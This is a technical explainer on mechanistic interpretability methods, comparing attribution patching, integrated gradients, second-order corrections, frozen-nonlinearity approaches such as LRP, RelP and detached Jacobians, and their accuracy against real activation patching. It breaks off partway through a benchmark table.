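A gradient fails on a saturated attention weight because it describes only the start of the patch. Integrated gradients, a method originally for measuring the influence of a network's inputs, averages the gradient over the whole distance. For one component,

∫₀¹ ∇F(a + tδ) · δ dt = F(a + δ) − F(a)

The full integral of the gradient along the path equals the patching effect exactly, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. The average slope along the path is the slope of the straight line between its two ends, like the average resistance of a diode over a large swing.

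Researchers approximate the integral with a sum over a few points. In the attention example, the true change is −0.95. The slopes at gaps of −1, 1, 3, 5 and 7 give an estimate of −0.89, and ten evenly spaced points give −0.93. Even a single slope from the middle of the path, at a gap of 2, gives −1.05. *Whose Effect Is It?* finds a similar advantage for midpoint gradients when patching a model's whole internal state at one position. When each prompt pair was used in both directions, the error from gradients at the start of the patch was about twice as large as the error from midpoint gradients and had the opposite sign.

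For a single component, the exact integral saves no work, because five gradients along its path take five forward and backward passes, while patching the component directly takes one forward pass. The method saves work only when many components share the same passes, which means changing all their activations together.

Hanna and colleagues do this for edges in a method called EAP-IG. They blend the token embeddings of the two prompts in five steps, from one prompt to the other, and run the whole model on each blend. The score for an edge is the change in u's output times the average gradient at v's input:

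I(u → v) ≈ δᵤ · (1/5) Σₖ ∇ᵥF(blend k)

Five runs now cover every edge, but the gradient at each blend also reflects changes in all the other components. For example, suppose f = xy, and x and y move together from (1, 1) to (3, 2). The average gradient for x is the average of y, 1.5, so x gets a score of 2 × 1.5 = 3. The average gradient for y is 2, so y gets a score of 1 × 2 = 2. The scores add up to the full change of 5, but patching x alone changes the output by 2, and patching y alone changes it by 1. The remaining 2 comes from changing both together, and the method splits it equally between x and y. That may be a reasonable way to share credit, but the scores don't predict the effect of patching either one alone.

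EAP-IG also makes it possible to use KL divergence, a popular output measure of how far the patched model's probabilities are from the original ones. Before any patch, the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero and attribution patching gives every edge a score of zero. Similarly, a small-signal model of a mixer with both inputs at 0 V has zero gain from either input. EAP-IG computes gradients on blended inputs, where the divergence and its gradient are no longer zero, so the scores become usable.

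Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. They judged each circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that remains when every edge outside the circuit takes its value from the other prompt. On many tasks, EAP-IG found more faithful circuits than edge attribution patching did, even when both methods' circuits contained most of the components in circuits found by hand. Circuits found by actual activation patching were sometimes even more faithful. A slower variant that blends each component's output instead of the embeddings performed about as well as EAP-IG.

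Both methods remain in use. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) and *Beyond Patching* (2026) both say that near-zero gradients are the known weakness of edge attribution patching and that EAP-IG is the response to it.

### Adding the second-order term

Instead of taking more gradients, one can keep the next term of the Taylor expansion. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate. The Hessian H would be far too large to write out, but differentiating ∇F · δ once more gives the product Hδ directly. They also use the term as a warning, dividing it by the first-order estimate:

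R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇F · δ|

For an activation with a single entry, this ratio is the same one that limits the size of a signal across a diode. If the ratio is near 1, curvature could change the estimate by as much as its own size.

Zhang and Wang compared the methods on 14 combinations of model and task. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. "IOI" means indirect object identification, and "facts" means completing factual statements. The five-step version splits the patch into five parts and applies the second-order formula to each.

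| Model and task | First-order | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

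One second-order step reduced the error in 13 of the 14 cases. In the other, Pythia-410M on IOI, the patches were so large that the squared term overshot and more than doubled the error. None of the methods helped much on factual statements. This is puzzling for integrated gradients because Zhang and Wang applied it to each head separately, so the full integral would have been exact. For the error to be 64 percent after ten steps, the output would have to change very abruptly between the sampled points, unless the estimates and the patches measured slightly different things.

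The attention example also shows why one extra term may not be enough. At a gap of 7, the curve's slope and curvature are both tiny, so the second-order forecast is −0.055, still only 6 percent of the true −0.95. R is more useful as a warning than the second-order term is as a correction, since R is 5 and taking five second-order steps gives −0.99. On Pythia-410M, flagging every component with R above 0.3 caught 89 percent of those with errors over 50 percent, but only 36 percent of the flagged components had errors that large.

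One attention head in GPT-2's circuit for indirect objects ranks 7th by real patching, but attribution patching underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th. Correcting the estimate with the second-order term moves the head up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang trace most of attribution patching's error to the layers after the patched component. For neurons, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for the activation function alone made the estimates much worse. This suggests that repairing the first nonlinearity after a patch can leave a large error from later layers. It doesn't refute the attention repair in AtP\*, which Zhang and Wang left out of their comparison because it works on queries and keys.

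The correction needs an extra backward pass for each component, because each has its own δ. An exact patch needs only one forward pass, which takes less compute. The warning score also requires the extra backward pass, because its numerator is the correction. A researcher who doubts the score of a particular head would therefore do better to patch that head.

Other recent methods change the rules of the backward pass, so they still need little compute. GIM (Edin and colleagues) adjusts how gradients pass through softmax and normalization, and relevance patching replaces gradients with other coefficients. Zhang and Wang found GIM less accurate than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 cases, although its designers were aiming for faithful circuits rather than accurate scores for single heads.

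### Correcting many estimates with a few exact patches

Exact patches can also improve the estimates for unpatched components. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt the errors of many components have the same sign. They patch a small, varied sample of neurons, take the median error, and add it to the estimate of every neuron they haven't patched. They use the remaining exact patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.

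With 256 patches per layer, this reduced the average error in Gemma-2-9B by 17 to 26 percent, compared with using the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates. In Qwen3-32B, the largest model Zhang and colleagues tested, the reduction was 14 to 18 percent. The sample has to include neurons with smaller estimates too. When they applied the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates to the rest, the average error rose in eight of nine settings.

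The number of estimates that need checking varies widely by task. In Gemma-2-9B, each MLP layer has 14,336 neurons. For subject-verb agreement, patching the 32 neurons with the largest estimates reduced the layer's total error to 1 percent of the total effect. Reducing the error to the same level required patching 2,416 neurons for indirect objects and 5,664 for factual statements, which is more than a third of the layer.

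Errors also recur from prompt to prompt, so measurements on some prompts can correct the estimate of a component's average effect on others. For attention heads on factual statements, this correction cut the error of the averages by 75 to 79 percent in two models. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error on indirect objects by 52 percent. Zhang and colleagues had measured each head mainly on prompts where its estimate was large, and the errors there probably didn't predict its errors on other prompts well.

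## Is freezing a nonlinearity the same as taking its derivative?

No. Attribution patching and small-signal analysis both use the derivative, which gives a component's response to a small change in its input. Freezing holds part of the component constant. This reproduces the component's output exactly but often mispredicts its response to a change, and for some inputs even the direction of that response.

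### The term that freezing drops

The nonlinear parts of a transformer mostly multiply their input by a factor that itself depends on the input:

f(x) = m(x) · x

For GELU, the factor is Φ(x). For RMSNorm, it is one over the denominator, and for an attention head, it is the attention pattern. Freezing replaces m(x) with m(x\*), its value on the prompt, which leaves a linear function with slope m(x\*). This is the frozen slope. The tangent slope comes from the product rule:

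f′(x) = m(x) + x · m′(x)

The first term is the frozen slope. Freezing drops the second term, which describes how the factor changes with the input. The table gives both terms for a small change δ in the input, leaving out RMSNorm's learned scales. In the table, φ is the slope of Φ, and vⱼ stands for xⱼW_OV, which is what the head copies from position j.

| Component | Response under freezing | Term that freezing drops |
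|---|---|---|
| GELU, z · Φ(z) | Φ(z) δ | z · φ(z) δ |
| SiLU, z · σ(z) | σ(z) δ | z · σ(z) (1 − σ(z)) δ |
| RMSNorm, x / RMS(x) | δ / RMS(x) | −x (x · δ) / (n · RMS(x)³) |
| Attention, Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ | Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ δvⱼ | Σⱼ δAᵢⱼ vⱼ |

The true first-order response is the sum of the two columns. In the last row, δAᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ (δsᵢⱼ − Σₖ Aᵢₖ δsᵢₖ), where δs is the change in the attention scores. Frozen attention therefore responds to a change in what a position holds but not to a change that moves attention from one position to another.

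Researchers can freeze the factor Φ(x) without building a second network by putting a stop-gradient (`detach` in PyTorch) on it. The forward pass still computes x · Φ(x), so the model's output doesn't change, but the backward pass treats Φ(x) as a constant. One ordinary backward pass then gives the frozen slopes for the whole network.

### GELU at −1

At an input of −1, GELU's output is −0.159. The frozen slope is Φ(−1), or +0.159. Adding the term that freezing drops, −1 × 0.242, gives the tangent slope, −0.083.

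If the input rises to −0.9, the output falls from −0.1587 to −0.1657, a change of −0.0070. The tangent slope predicts −0.0083, which is about right. The frozen slope predicts +0.0159, more than twice the size of the true change and in the wrong direction.

GELU has its minimum at an input of about −0.75, and SiLU at about −1.28. Below these points the derivative is negative, but the frozen slope is still positive because it equals Φ(x) for GELU and σ(x) for SiLU. Both slopes approach 1 for large positive inputs and 0 for large negative inputs, so the difference matters mostly in between.

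ReLU has no such problem. Its factor changes only at zero. Everywhere else m′ is zero, freezing drops nothing, and the two slopes agree.

### RMSNorm on (3, 4)

The vector (3, 4) has an RMS of 3.54, so RMSNorm turns it into (0.849, 1.131). Scaling the input by 1.1 gives (3.3, 4.4). The RMS also rises by 10 percent, so the output doesn't change. The derivative correctly predicts no change, but the frozen version still divides by 3.54, so it predicts a 10 percent rise to (0.933, 1.245).

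Freezing also leaves out how entries affect each other. If only the first entry rises, from 3 to 3.1, the true output changes by +0.018 in the first entry and −0.014 in the second. The derivative gives the same figures to three decimal places. The frozen version gives +0.028 in the first entry and no change in the second.

The dropped term contains x · δ, so it is zero when the change δ is perpendicular to the residual stream x. Patching one head usually produces a nearly perpendicular change, so freezing the denominator causes little error in that case. The error is largest when the change is parallel to x.

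### Gates and the half rule

Despite these errors, freezing is useful when a researcher wants to divide an output among the inputs that produced it. The usual method is to multiply each input by its slope and add up the results, but with tangent slopes the total often doesn't equal the output.

For RMSNorm, the total credit is zero. Multiplying the derivative by the input (3, 4) gives the output's response to scaling the whole vector, and scaling doesn't change the output. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) call this "relevance collapse" in *RelP* because all the credit disappears at the normalization layer.

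For a gate, as for the product xy earlier, the contributions add up to twice the output. If the gate is 2 and the value is 3, the output is 6, but each contributes 6, for a total of 12.

Both errors follow from Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. If scaling all the inputs by any positive c multiplies the output by cᵏ, then multiplying each input by its tangent slope and adding the results gives k times the output. k is 0 for RMSNorm, 1 for a ReLU layer without biases, and 2 for a product of two inputs. Freezing RMSNorm's denominator makes k equal to 1, so the contributions add up to the output.

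For a gate, the analyst has to choose what to freeze. The half rule freezes half of the product:

y = ½ (g · s) + ½ [g · s]_const

The output is still 6, but both slopes are halved, so the gate and the value contribute 3 each. *MambaLRP* (2024) uses this instead of freezing one factor because the result stays closer to the direction of the gradient.

Freezing only the gate gives all 6 to the value. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) calls this rule signal-take-all and compares it with the equal split and with a proportional rule, which here would give 2.4 to the gate and 3.6 to the value. For the standard LSTM, an older type of gated network, the paper derives signal-take-all, but not the equal split, from a Taylor expansion of a simplified model.

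None of these rules describes how the output responds to the gate. If the gate rises from 2 to 2.2, the output rises by 0.6, as the tangent slope predicts. The half rule predicts 0.3, and signal-take-all predicts no change.

### Two resistances, two questions

For an activation function without bias terms, the frozen slope is the output divided by the input, so it corresponds to the inverse of the diode's static resistance. The tangent slope corresponds to the inverse of the differential resistance. In an ordinary diode, the two resistances differ in size but not in sign. GELU at −1 is more like a tunnel diode, where the two resistances have opposite signs over part of the range because the current falls as the voltage rises, even though both are positive.

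Freezing a nonlinearity is a way to divide an output among the inputs that produced it. Predicting how the output would respond to a small change requires the derivative. An engineer who wants an amplifier's gain therefore needs the derivative, as does a researcher who wants to know what a small intervention would do.

Suppose GELU's input of −1 is the sum of +2 from one head and −3 from another. Multiplying each by the frozen slope splits the output of −0.159 exactly into +0.317 and −0.476. Removing the second head would make the input 2 and the output 1.954, a rise of 2.11 rather than 0.476. The tangent slope is even less accurate, predicting a fall of 0.25, because removing the head is a large change.

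The frozen slope exactly predicts one large change: when the whole input goes from −1 to 0, GELU's output rises by 0.159. GELU is zero at zero, so the line from the origin to the operating point also joins the two ends of this change, like the line used to calculate a diode's average resistance. DeepLIFT, another attribution method, uses such a line from any chosen reference input. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) writes its slope as (f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄), where z̄ is the reference value. When z̄ is zero, this is GELU's frozen slope.

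Freezing no longer matches static resistance when there is a bias. Suppose the −3 is a bias term instead of the output of a head. The frozen function of the remaining input x is then 0.159x − 0.476. Its line passes through the operating point but not the origin, so its slope of 0.159 is no longer the ratio of output to input, which is −0.079. Like the linear equivalent circuit in the Twente chapter, the model needs a constant source to give the right total.

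### When the constants carry most of the output

Navarrete Michelini, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *A Tour of Convolutional Networks Guided by Linear Interpreters*, found that this constant can be most of what there is to explain. They studied convolutional networks, which process images, and wrote the frozen network for an image x₀ as

y = F(x₀) x + r(x₀)

Here x is any probe image, F(x₀) is a matrix, and r(x₀) is a constant. They called this a linear interpreter and required it to reproduce the network's output when x equals x₀. A first-order Taylor expansion around x₀ also meets this requirement, with the derivative as the matrix and the remaining terms as the constant. They preferred "freezing" to "linearization" because they weren't looking for an approximation. In their view, the network makes decisions about an image, such as which ReLUs are on and which pixel a pooling layer selects,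 and holding those decisions fixed happens to leave a linear system.

A blank probe, with every pixel at zero, gives the constant. The researchers had expected it to be small, as earlier work had found in networks that enlarge images. In image classifiers, it contributed most of the score: 78.5 percent in AlexNet, 85.5 percent in VGG-19 and 95.0 percent in DenseNet-161, averaged over 100 images. The constant is the sum of all the layers' bias terms, each carried forward through the frozen network. In VGG-19, most of it came from the first two convolutional layers and the last three.

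The image still affects the classifiers' scores, partly by determining which biases get through. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(0.5x + 2) outputs 2.5 at x = 1, with 0.5 coming from the input and 2, or 80 percent, from the bias. If x falls to −5, the unit switches off and the bias contributes nothing. A frozen network keeps these on/off states fixed.

Navarrete Michelini and colleagues also projected the bias contributions back onto the pixels, so that the pixels' shares added up to the score. The resulting images were hard to read because neighbouring pixels often had opposite signs and the largest values weren't always on the object. Patterns became clear only when the researchers compared each pixel's contribution to one label with its contributions to all the others.

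### Layer-wise relevance propagation

A second line of work arrived at frozen slopes by trying to divide up a score without losing any of it. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, dates from 2015. It starts with the output score, called relevance, and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its sum:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢ wᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

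In this formula, zᵢ is the activation of an input, wᵢⱼ is its weight, and zⱼ is the sum that unit j computes. If a unit has relevance 3 and a sum of 6, with 4 from one input and 2 from another, the inputs receive relevances of 2 and 1. The total relevance stays at 3, a property called conservation.

A backward pass can compute the formula, even though it contains no derivatives. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) proves that for a linear layer the formula gives the same result as multiplying each activation by its gradient. Using gradients also avoids dividing by zⱼ, which may be close to zero. For an activation function, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* shows that LRP is equivalent to a backward pass in which the frozen slope, f(z)/z, replaces the tangent slope, f′(z). The two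 slopes are equal for ReLU. Accordingly, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) found that LRP reduces to activation times gradient when the activation functions are piecewise linear and the calculation includes the biases.

*XAI for Transformers* (2022) found that transformers need further rules because activation times gradient fails to conserve relevance in attention heads and LayerNorm. It therefore treats the attention pattern and the normalization denominator as constants. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues add a frozen factor for GELU and SiLU, and the half rule for gates. Arora and colleagues use the same set of rules to trace circuits of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.

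Circuit-tracing work has also used freezing without the LRP framework. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) studied a small model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. To find which earlier features activated a given MLP feature, they froze the factor in the MLP's activation function, which let them calculate each earlier feature's contribution without patching. They called this the "Approximate Direct Contribution". The contributions add up exactly, apart from biases and whatever the features fail to reconstruct, but there are other ways to divide the credit.

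### Golden's detached Jacobian

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, froze every nonlinearity in a language model at once, so that a single set of matrices covers the whole computation from token embeddings to the final output vector. The Jacobian of a function is the matrix of all its tangent slopes. Golden put stop-gradients on the normalization denominators, the factors in the activation functions and the attention patterns, and then computed the Jacobian of the altered network. This "detached Jacobian" contains one matrix Jᵢ⁺ for each input token, and the output is

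y = Σᵢ Jᵢ⁺ xᵢ

There is no constant term because the linear layers in the models Golden tested have no biases. The idea comes from image-denoising networks that other researchers deliberately built without biases. In a network with only ReLUs and no biases, the ordinary Jacobian reconstructs the output to nearly machine precision without stop-gradients, as Arcadia Science has also reported.

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), an earlier version of Golden's paper, reports a relative reconstruction error for Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models of about 10⁻³ with 16-bit numbers and 10⁻⁶ with 32-bit numbers.

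| Model family | 16-bit | 32-bit | 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | about 10⁻³ | about 10⁻⁶ | below 10⁻¹³ |
| Qwen 3 | about 10⁻³ | about 10⁻⁶ | below 10⁻¹³ |
| Gemma 3 | about 10⁻³ | about 10⁻⁶ | below 10⁻¹³ |

The error shrinks as arithmetic precision increases and is of the same order in all three families, as expected if rounding were its only source. The ordinary Jacobian's reconstruction was far from the output.

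That comparison counts less against the derivative than it seems to. The ordinary Jacobian times the input gives the response to scaling all the embeddings, and there is no reason to expect that to equal the output. The tangent model also reproduces the output exactly at the operating point if its constant term is included, as any Taylor expansion does. Freezing differs in that it needs no constant term, so it assigns the whole output to the input tokens.

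Golden then applied singular value decomposition to each matrix, which splits it into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength. One or two pairs dominated. Stable rank is the sum of the squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength, so it equals 1 if there is only one pair. Over 100 short phrases, the average stable rank for the first token was 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B.

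Many of the directions corresponded to recognizable words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The strongest output directions included "most" and "first", and the input directions included "bridge" and "Marin". The same layer-by-layer analysis of Qwen 3 14B gave mostly unintelligible words in the early layers and words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit" from about layer 25.

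In a pilot test, Golden also used the matrices to steer models. Golden applied a matrix computed on "The Golden Gate" to the embeddings of an unrelated prompt at a middle layer, then blended the result with the layer's normal output. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". Gemma 3 12B's output mentioned a Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge".

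### What exact reconstruction establishes

If the error is no larger than rounding error, the stop-gradients cover every nonlinearity and no bias contributes to the output, so the tokens' contributions add up to the output. This is a useful check on the method but a weak test of the matrices themselves.

Many matrices pass the same test. In Llama 3.2 3B, each token's matrix has 3,072 rows and columns, or about 9.4 million entries, while matching the output imposes only 3,072 conditions in total. It is easy to construct a matrix that meets them without using the network's weights at all. If the input is x = (3, 4) and the output is y = (1, 2), the matrix yxᵀ / (x · x) is

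| | |
|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 0.24 | 0.32 |

Multiplying the artificial matrix by (3, 4) gives exactly (1, 2). Its stable rank is 1, its only input direction is the input, and its only output direction is the output. So a low stable rank and leading directions that match the prompt and the prediction are weak evidence that a matrix describes the network's computation. The weaker directions are more informative, because the artificial matrix has none. The intermediate layers, where related words appear before the final prediction, are also more informative.

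The steering results have a similar weakness. A matrix with a stable rank close to 1 maps most inputs to nearly the same direction, or its opposite. Such a matrix, computed on "The Golden Gate", would push almost any prompt towards "Bridge", even if it did not capture how the model handles other text.

Even among matrices that come from the network's weights, more than one can reconstruct the output exactly. Golden's first version uses the signal-take-all rule, which freezes the whole SiLU branch of a gated MLP and gives all the credit to the other branch. Arora and colleagues use the half rule, which splits the credit equally between the branches. Suppose one token supplies a gate of 2 and another supplies a value of 3, so the output is 6. Golden's rule credits the tokens with 0 and 6, while the half rule credits them with 3 each. Both sets of credits add up to 6, but a researcher would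 draw different circuits from them.

Reconstruction on one prompt also doesn't show whether the matrix works for nearby inputs. In a ReLU network, the same matrix holds until a unit switches on or off, but in a transformer the frozen factors vary continuously with the input, so the matrix is exact only at the operating point. Golden acknowledges this, and the published version of the paper calls the models "pointwise" linear, while the earlier version called them locally linear. Golden also argues that nearby inputs matter less for language models, because their inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens and never points in between.

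That is a reasonable defence if the aim is to describe the computation on one prompt. It doesn't help with circuit tracing, where researchers change activations inside the network and can set them to any value. To test whether frozen slopes predict the results of such changes, researchers have to make the changes and compare the results with the predictions. Relevance patching, the method in *RelP*, allows a direct comparison because it estimates the effect of a real patch by multiplying each change in activation by a frozen slope.

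## Do frozen networks predict real interventions better than gradients do?

Frozen networks usually predict real interventions better than gradients do on the one task where researchers have compared the two directly. The advantage is large for MLP outputs and the residual stream, and small for most attention outputs. Frozen networks have also identified the neurons in a circuit better than integrated gradients have, but they have identified attention heads and whole MLPs no better than plain gradients have.

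### Relevance patching against real patches

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts in which the two names swap roles. They patched the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs, and measured how each patch changed the logit difference. They then estimated the same effects with attribution patching and with relevance patching (RelP), which need the same number of passes. The table gives the correlation between estimated and real effects, where 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line.

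| Model | MLP, gradient | MLP, RelP | Attention, gradient | Attention, RelP | Residual stream, gradient | Residual stream, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
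| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

RelP's estimates correlated better with the real effects than gradient estimates did in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the gradient estimates were almost unrelated to the real effects. For attention outputs, the two methods' correlations differed by less than 0.04 in six of the eight models, because gradients already worked well there.

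RelP did worst on Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the study. Its estimates there accounted for only 30 to 39 percent of the variation in real effects, based on the squared correlations. The study included only one model of that size, so the cause could be size or something particular to Qwen2-7B.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues froze the normalization denominators and the factors in the activation functions, and used the half rule in the models with gated MLPs. They didn't freeze the attention patterns, so gradients passed through softmax as usual. The results are therefore evidence for freezing normalization and activation functions, but not for or against freezing attention. The researchers suggest that better rules for attention might improve the estimates there. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) experiments with one such rule, which conserves relevance through the softmax.

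### What the correlations leave open

Correlation doesn't measure whether estimates have the right scale. If every estimate were ten times too large, the correlation would still be perfect, but a researcher who used the estimates to predict how far a patch would move the "Rome" logit would get the wrong answer.

A few large effects can also dominate the correlation. Suppose five components have true effects of 3, 0.2, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, and a method estimates 6, −0.2, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1. The largest estimate is double the true effect and the other four have the wrong sign, yet the correlation is 0.98.

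A low correlation can be just as misleading. If the true effects are 2, 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, and a method gets all of them right except the first, which it estimates as −0.5, the correlation is 0.08. Something like this may have happened in GPT-2 Small, where Nanda found that gradients failed badly for the first MLP but worked for nearly all the others. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also single out the first MLP, where RelP is visibly better. Part of the gap between 0.195 and 0.992 may therefore come from that layer.

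The task matters too. All the correlations come from short prompts with one-token answers, built from three templates. Zhang and Wang found that attribution patching's errors on Llama-3.1-8B were more than twice as large for factual statements as for indirect objects. The RelP study doesn't show whether freezing would help with factual statements.

### Why a worse derivative can give a better forecast

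For a small enough change, the tangent slope always predicts the effect at least as well as the frozen slope. But a patch replaces a whole activation, and the frozen slope can be closer than the tangent slope to the average slope over that larger change.

In normalization, the accuracy of freezing the denominator depends on whether the patch changes the length of the residual stream vector. If the patch only rotates the vector, the denominator stays the same, so freezing it gives exactly the right answer however large the rotation. The derivative is not exact in this case, because it discards the part of the change that lies along the original vector.

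If the patch turns the vector through an angle θ and multiplies its length by c, the errors, as a fraction of the normalized vector's length, are

frozen: |c − 1|

derivative: √((c − 1)² sin²θ + (1 − cos θ)²)

If a patch lengthens the vector by 10 percent and turns it by 10 degrees, the error is 0.10 with freezing and 0.02 with the derivative. If it turns the vector by 60 degrees instead, the error is still 0.10 with freezing but 0.51 with the derivative. The two errors are equal at about 25 degrees. Beyond 60 degrees, freezing is more accurate unless the patch more than doubles the vector's length. This fits what Kramár and colleagues found in their toy model of normalization.

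This would also explain why RelP gains so little on most attention outputs. One attention layer's output usually changes the direction of the residual stream only slightly, so there is little error to remove. By contrast, a patch to the residual stream replaces the whole vector.

For a similar reason, freezing an activation function can predict the effect of a patch better than using its gradient. If a patch moves GELU's input from −1 to 1, its output rises by 1.00. The frozen slope at −1 predicts a rise of 0.32, while the tangent slope predicts a fall of 0.17.

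In gated MLPs, errors can multiply from layer to layer. Suppose three layers in a row each multiply their input by itself, so an input x becomes x⁸. At x = 1, the tangent slope is 8. If x rises by 1 percent, the tangent predicts a rise of 8 percent in the output, close to the actual 8.3 percent. But if a patch sets x to zero, the output falls by 1, while the tangent predicts a fall of 8. The half rule halves the slope at each layer, so the overall slope is 1, which predicts the fall exactly.

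Gates can't explain the gains in GPT-2 and Pythia, though, because those models have no gates. Their gains must come from freezing normalization, activation functions or both. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues always froze the two together, so their results don't separate the effects. Kramár and colleagues tested the normalization explanation directly, but in a toy model rather than a language model. So far, only arithmetic supports the explanations based on activation functions and gates.

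Rezaei Jafari and colleagues blame noise, arguing that gradients become unreliable in large, deep networks. They didn't measure the noise, and their results are mixed. Across the three sizes of GPT-2, the gradient's correlation for attention outputs falls from 0.979 to 0.461, but for MLP outputs it rises from 0.195 to 0.551, then falls to 0.006. Zhang and Wang's results point to curvature instead, at least for attention heads in GPT-2, where second-order corrections removed most of the error.

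### Finding neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

Another way to test a method is to use it to choose a circuit and then check that circuit in the original network. Arora and colleagues did this for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked MLP neurons by their average score on 300 prompt pairs, took the top k as the circuit, and tested it on 40 other pairs. They used the linearized network only to select the neurons, and ran all the ablations in the original network, with attention and normalization working normally.

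Let m be the logit difference between the correct and incorrect verb forms. Write m(M) for its value in the intact model, m(∅) for its value when every candidate neuron is held at its average activation, and m(C) for its value when only the neurons outside the circuit are. Then

circuit faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness has the same formula, but it is measured with the circuit ablated and everything else intact. Despite the name, a perfect circuit has a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it can do the task. For example, suppose the logit difference is 4 in the intact model and 0 with every neuron ablated. If it is 3.8 with the circuit alone and 0.2 without the circuit, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05.

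With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough to bring both measures close to their ideal values. The model has about 459,000 neurons at each token position. Integrated gradients needed more neurons to do as well, and took ten backward passes to RelP's one. The frozen parts here included the attention patterns, unlike in the correlation study.

Much of the circuit's small size comes from a separate choice about which values to treat as neurons. Earlier work often used the entries of an MLP's output vector. Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the MLP, before the second matrix mixes them, which made circuits about 100 times smaller even with integrated gradients.

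RelP also doesn't always outperform integrated gradients. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues traced agreement in Pythia-70M using learned features instead of neurons, the two methods produced about equally faithful circuits. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance.

RelP can beat integrated gradients even though integrated gradients, with enough steps, gives the exact effect of patching a single neuron. Arora and colleagues point out that ten steps give only an approximation. The test also ablates hundreds of thousands of neurons at once, and a method that predicts each neuron's separate effect well can still choose a poor group if the neurons interact. Freezing with the half rule gives neurons shares that add up to the output, which may suit a test of groups better, but nobody has checked whether that explains RelP's advantage.

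Arora and colleagues also tested connections between neurons, ranking the edges among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons. The best method used RelP with extra stop-gradients on the MLPs between the two neurons, so that each edge's score measured only their direct connection. It reached over 80 percent faithfulness with about 100,000 edges. Without the extra stop-gradients, each edge's score also included effects that passed through other neurons, and the circuits were worse.

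The researchers also changed neurons' activations to see whether the model's answers changed as expected. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they picked 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from a circuit of 257 and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state. These results support the roles the researchers gave the groups. But they chose the multiplier for each group from a range of −4 to 4, so the experiment doesn't test whether the frozen slopes predict the size of each effect.

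### A tie on the standard benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests circuits made of attention heads and whole MLPs. It measures how far faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuits of many sizes, so lower scores are better. Edges outside the circuit take their values from the other prompt instead of an average. Arora and colleagues ran RelP on the benchmark's five tasks for Llama 3.1 and compared it with published scores for edge attribution patching (EAP) and EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG).

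| Method | Indirect objects | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science, easy | Science, hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
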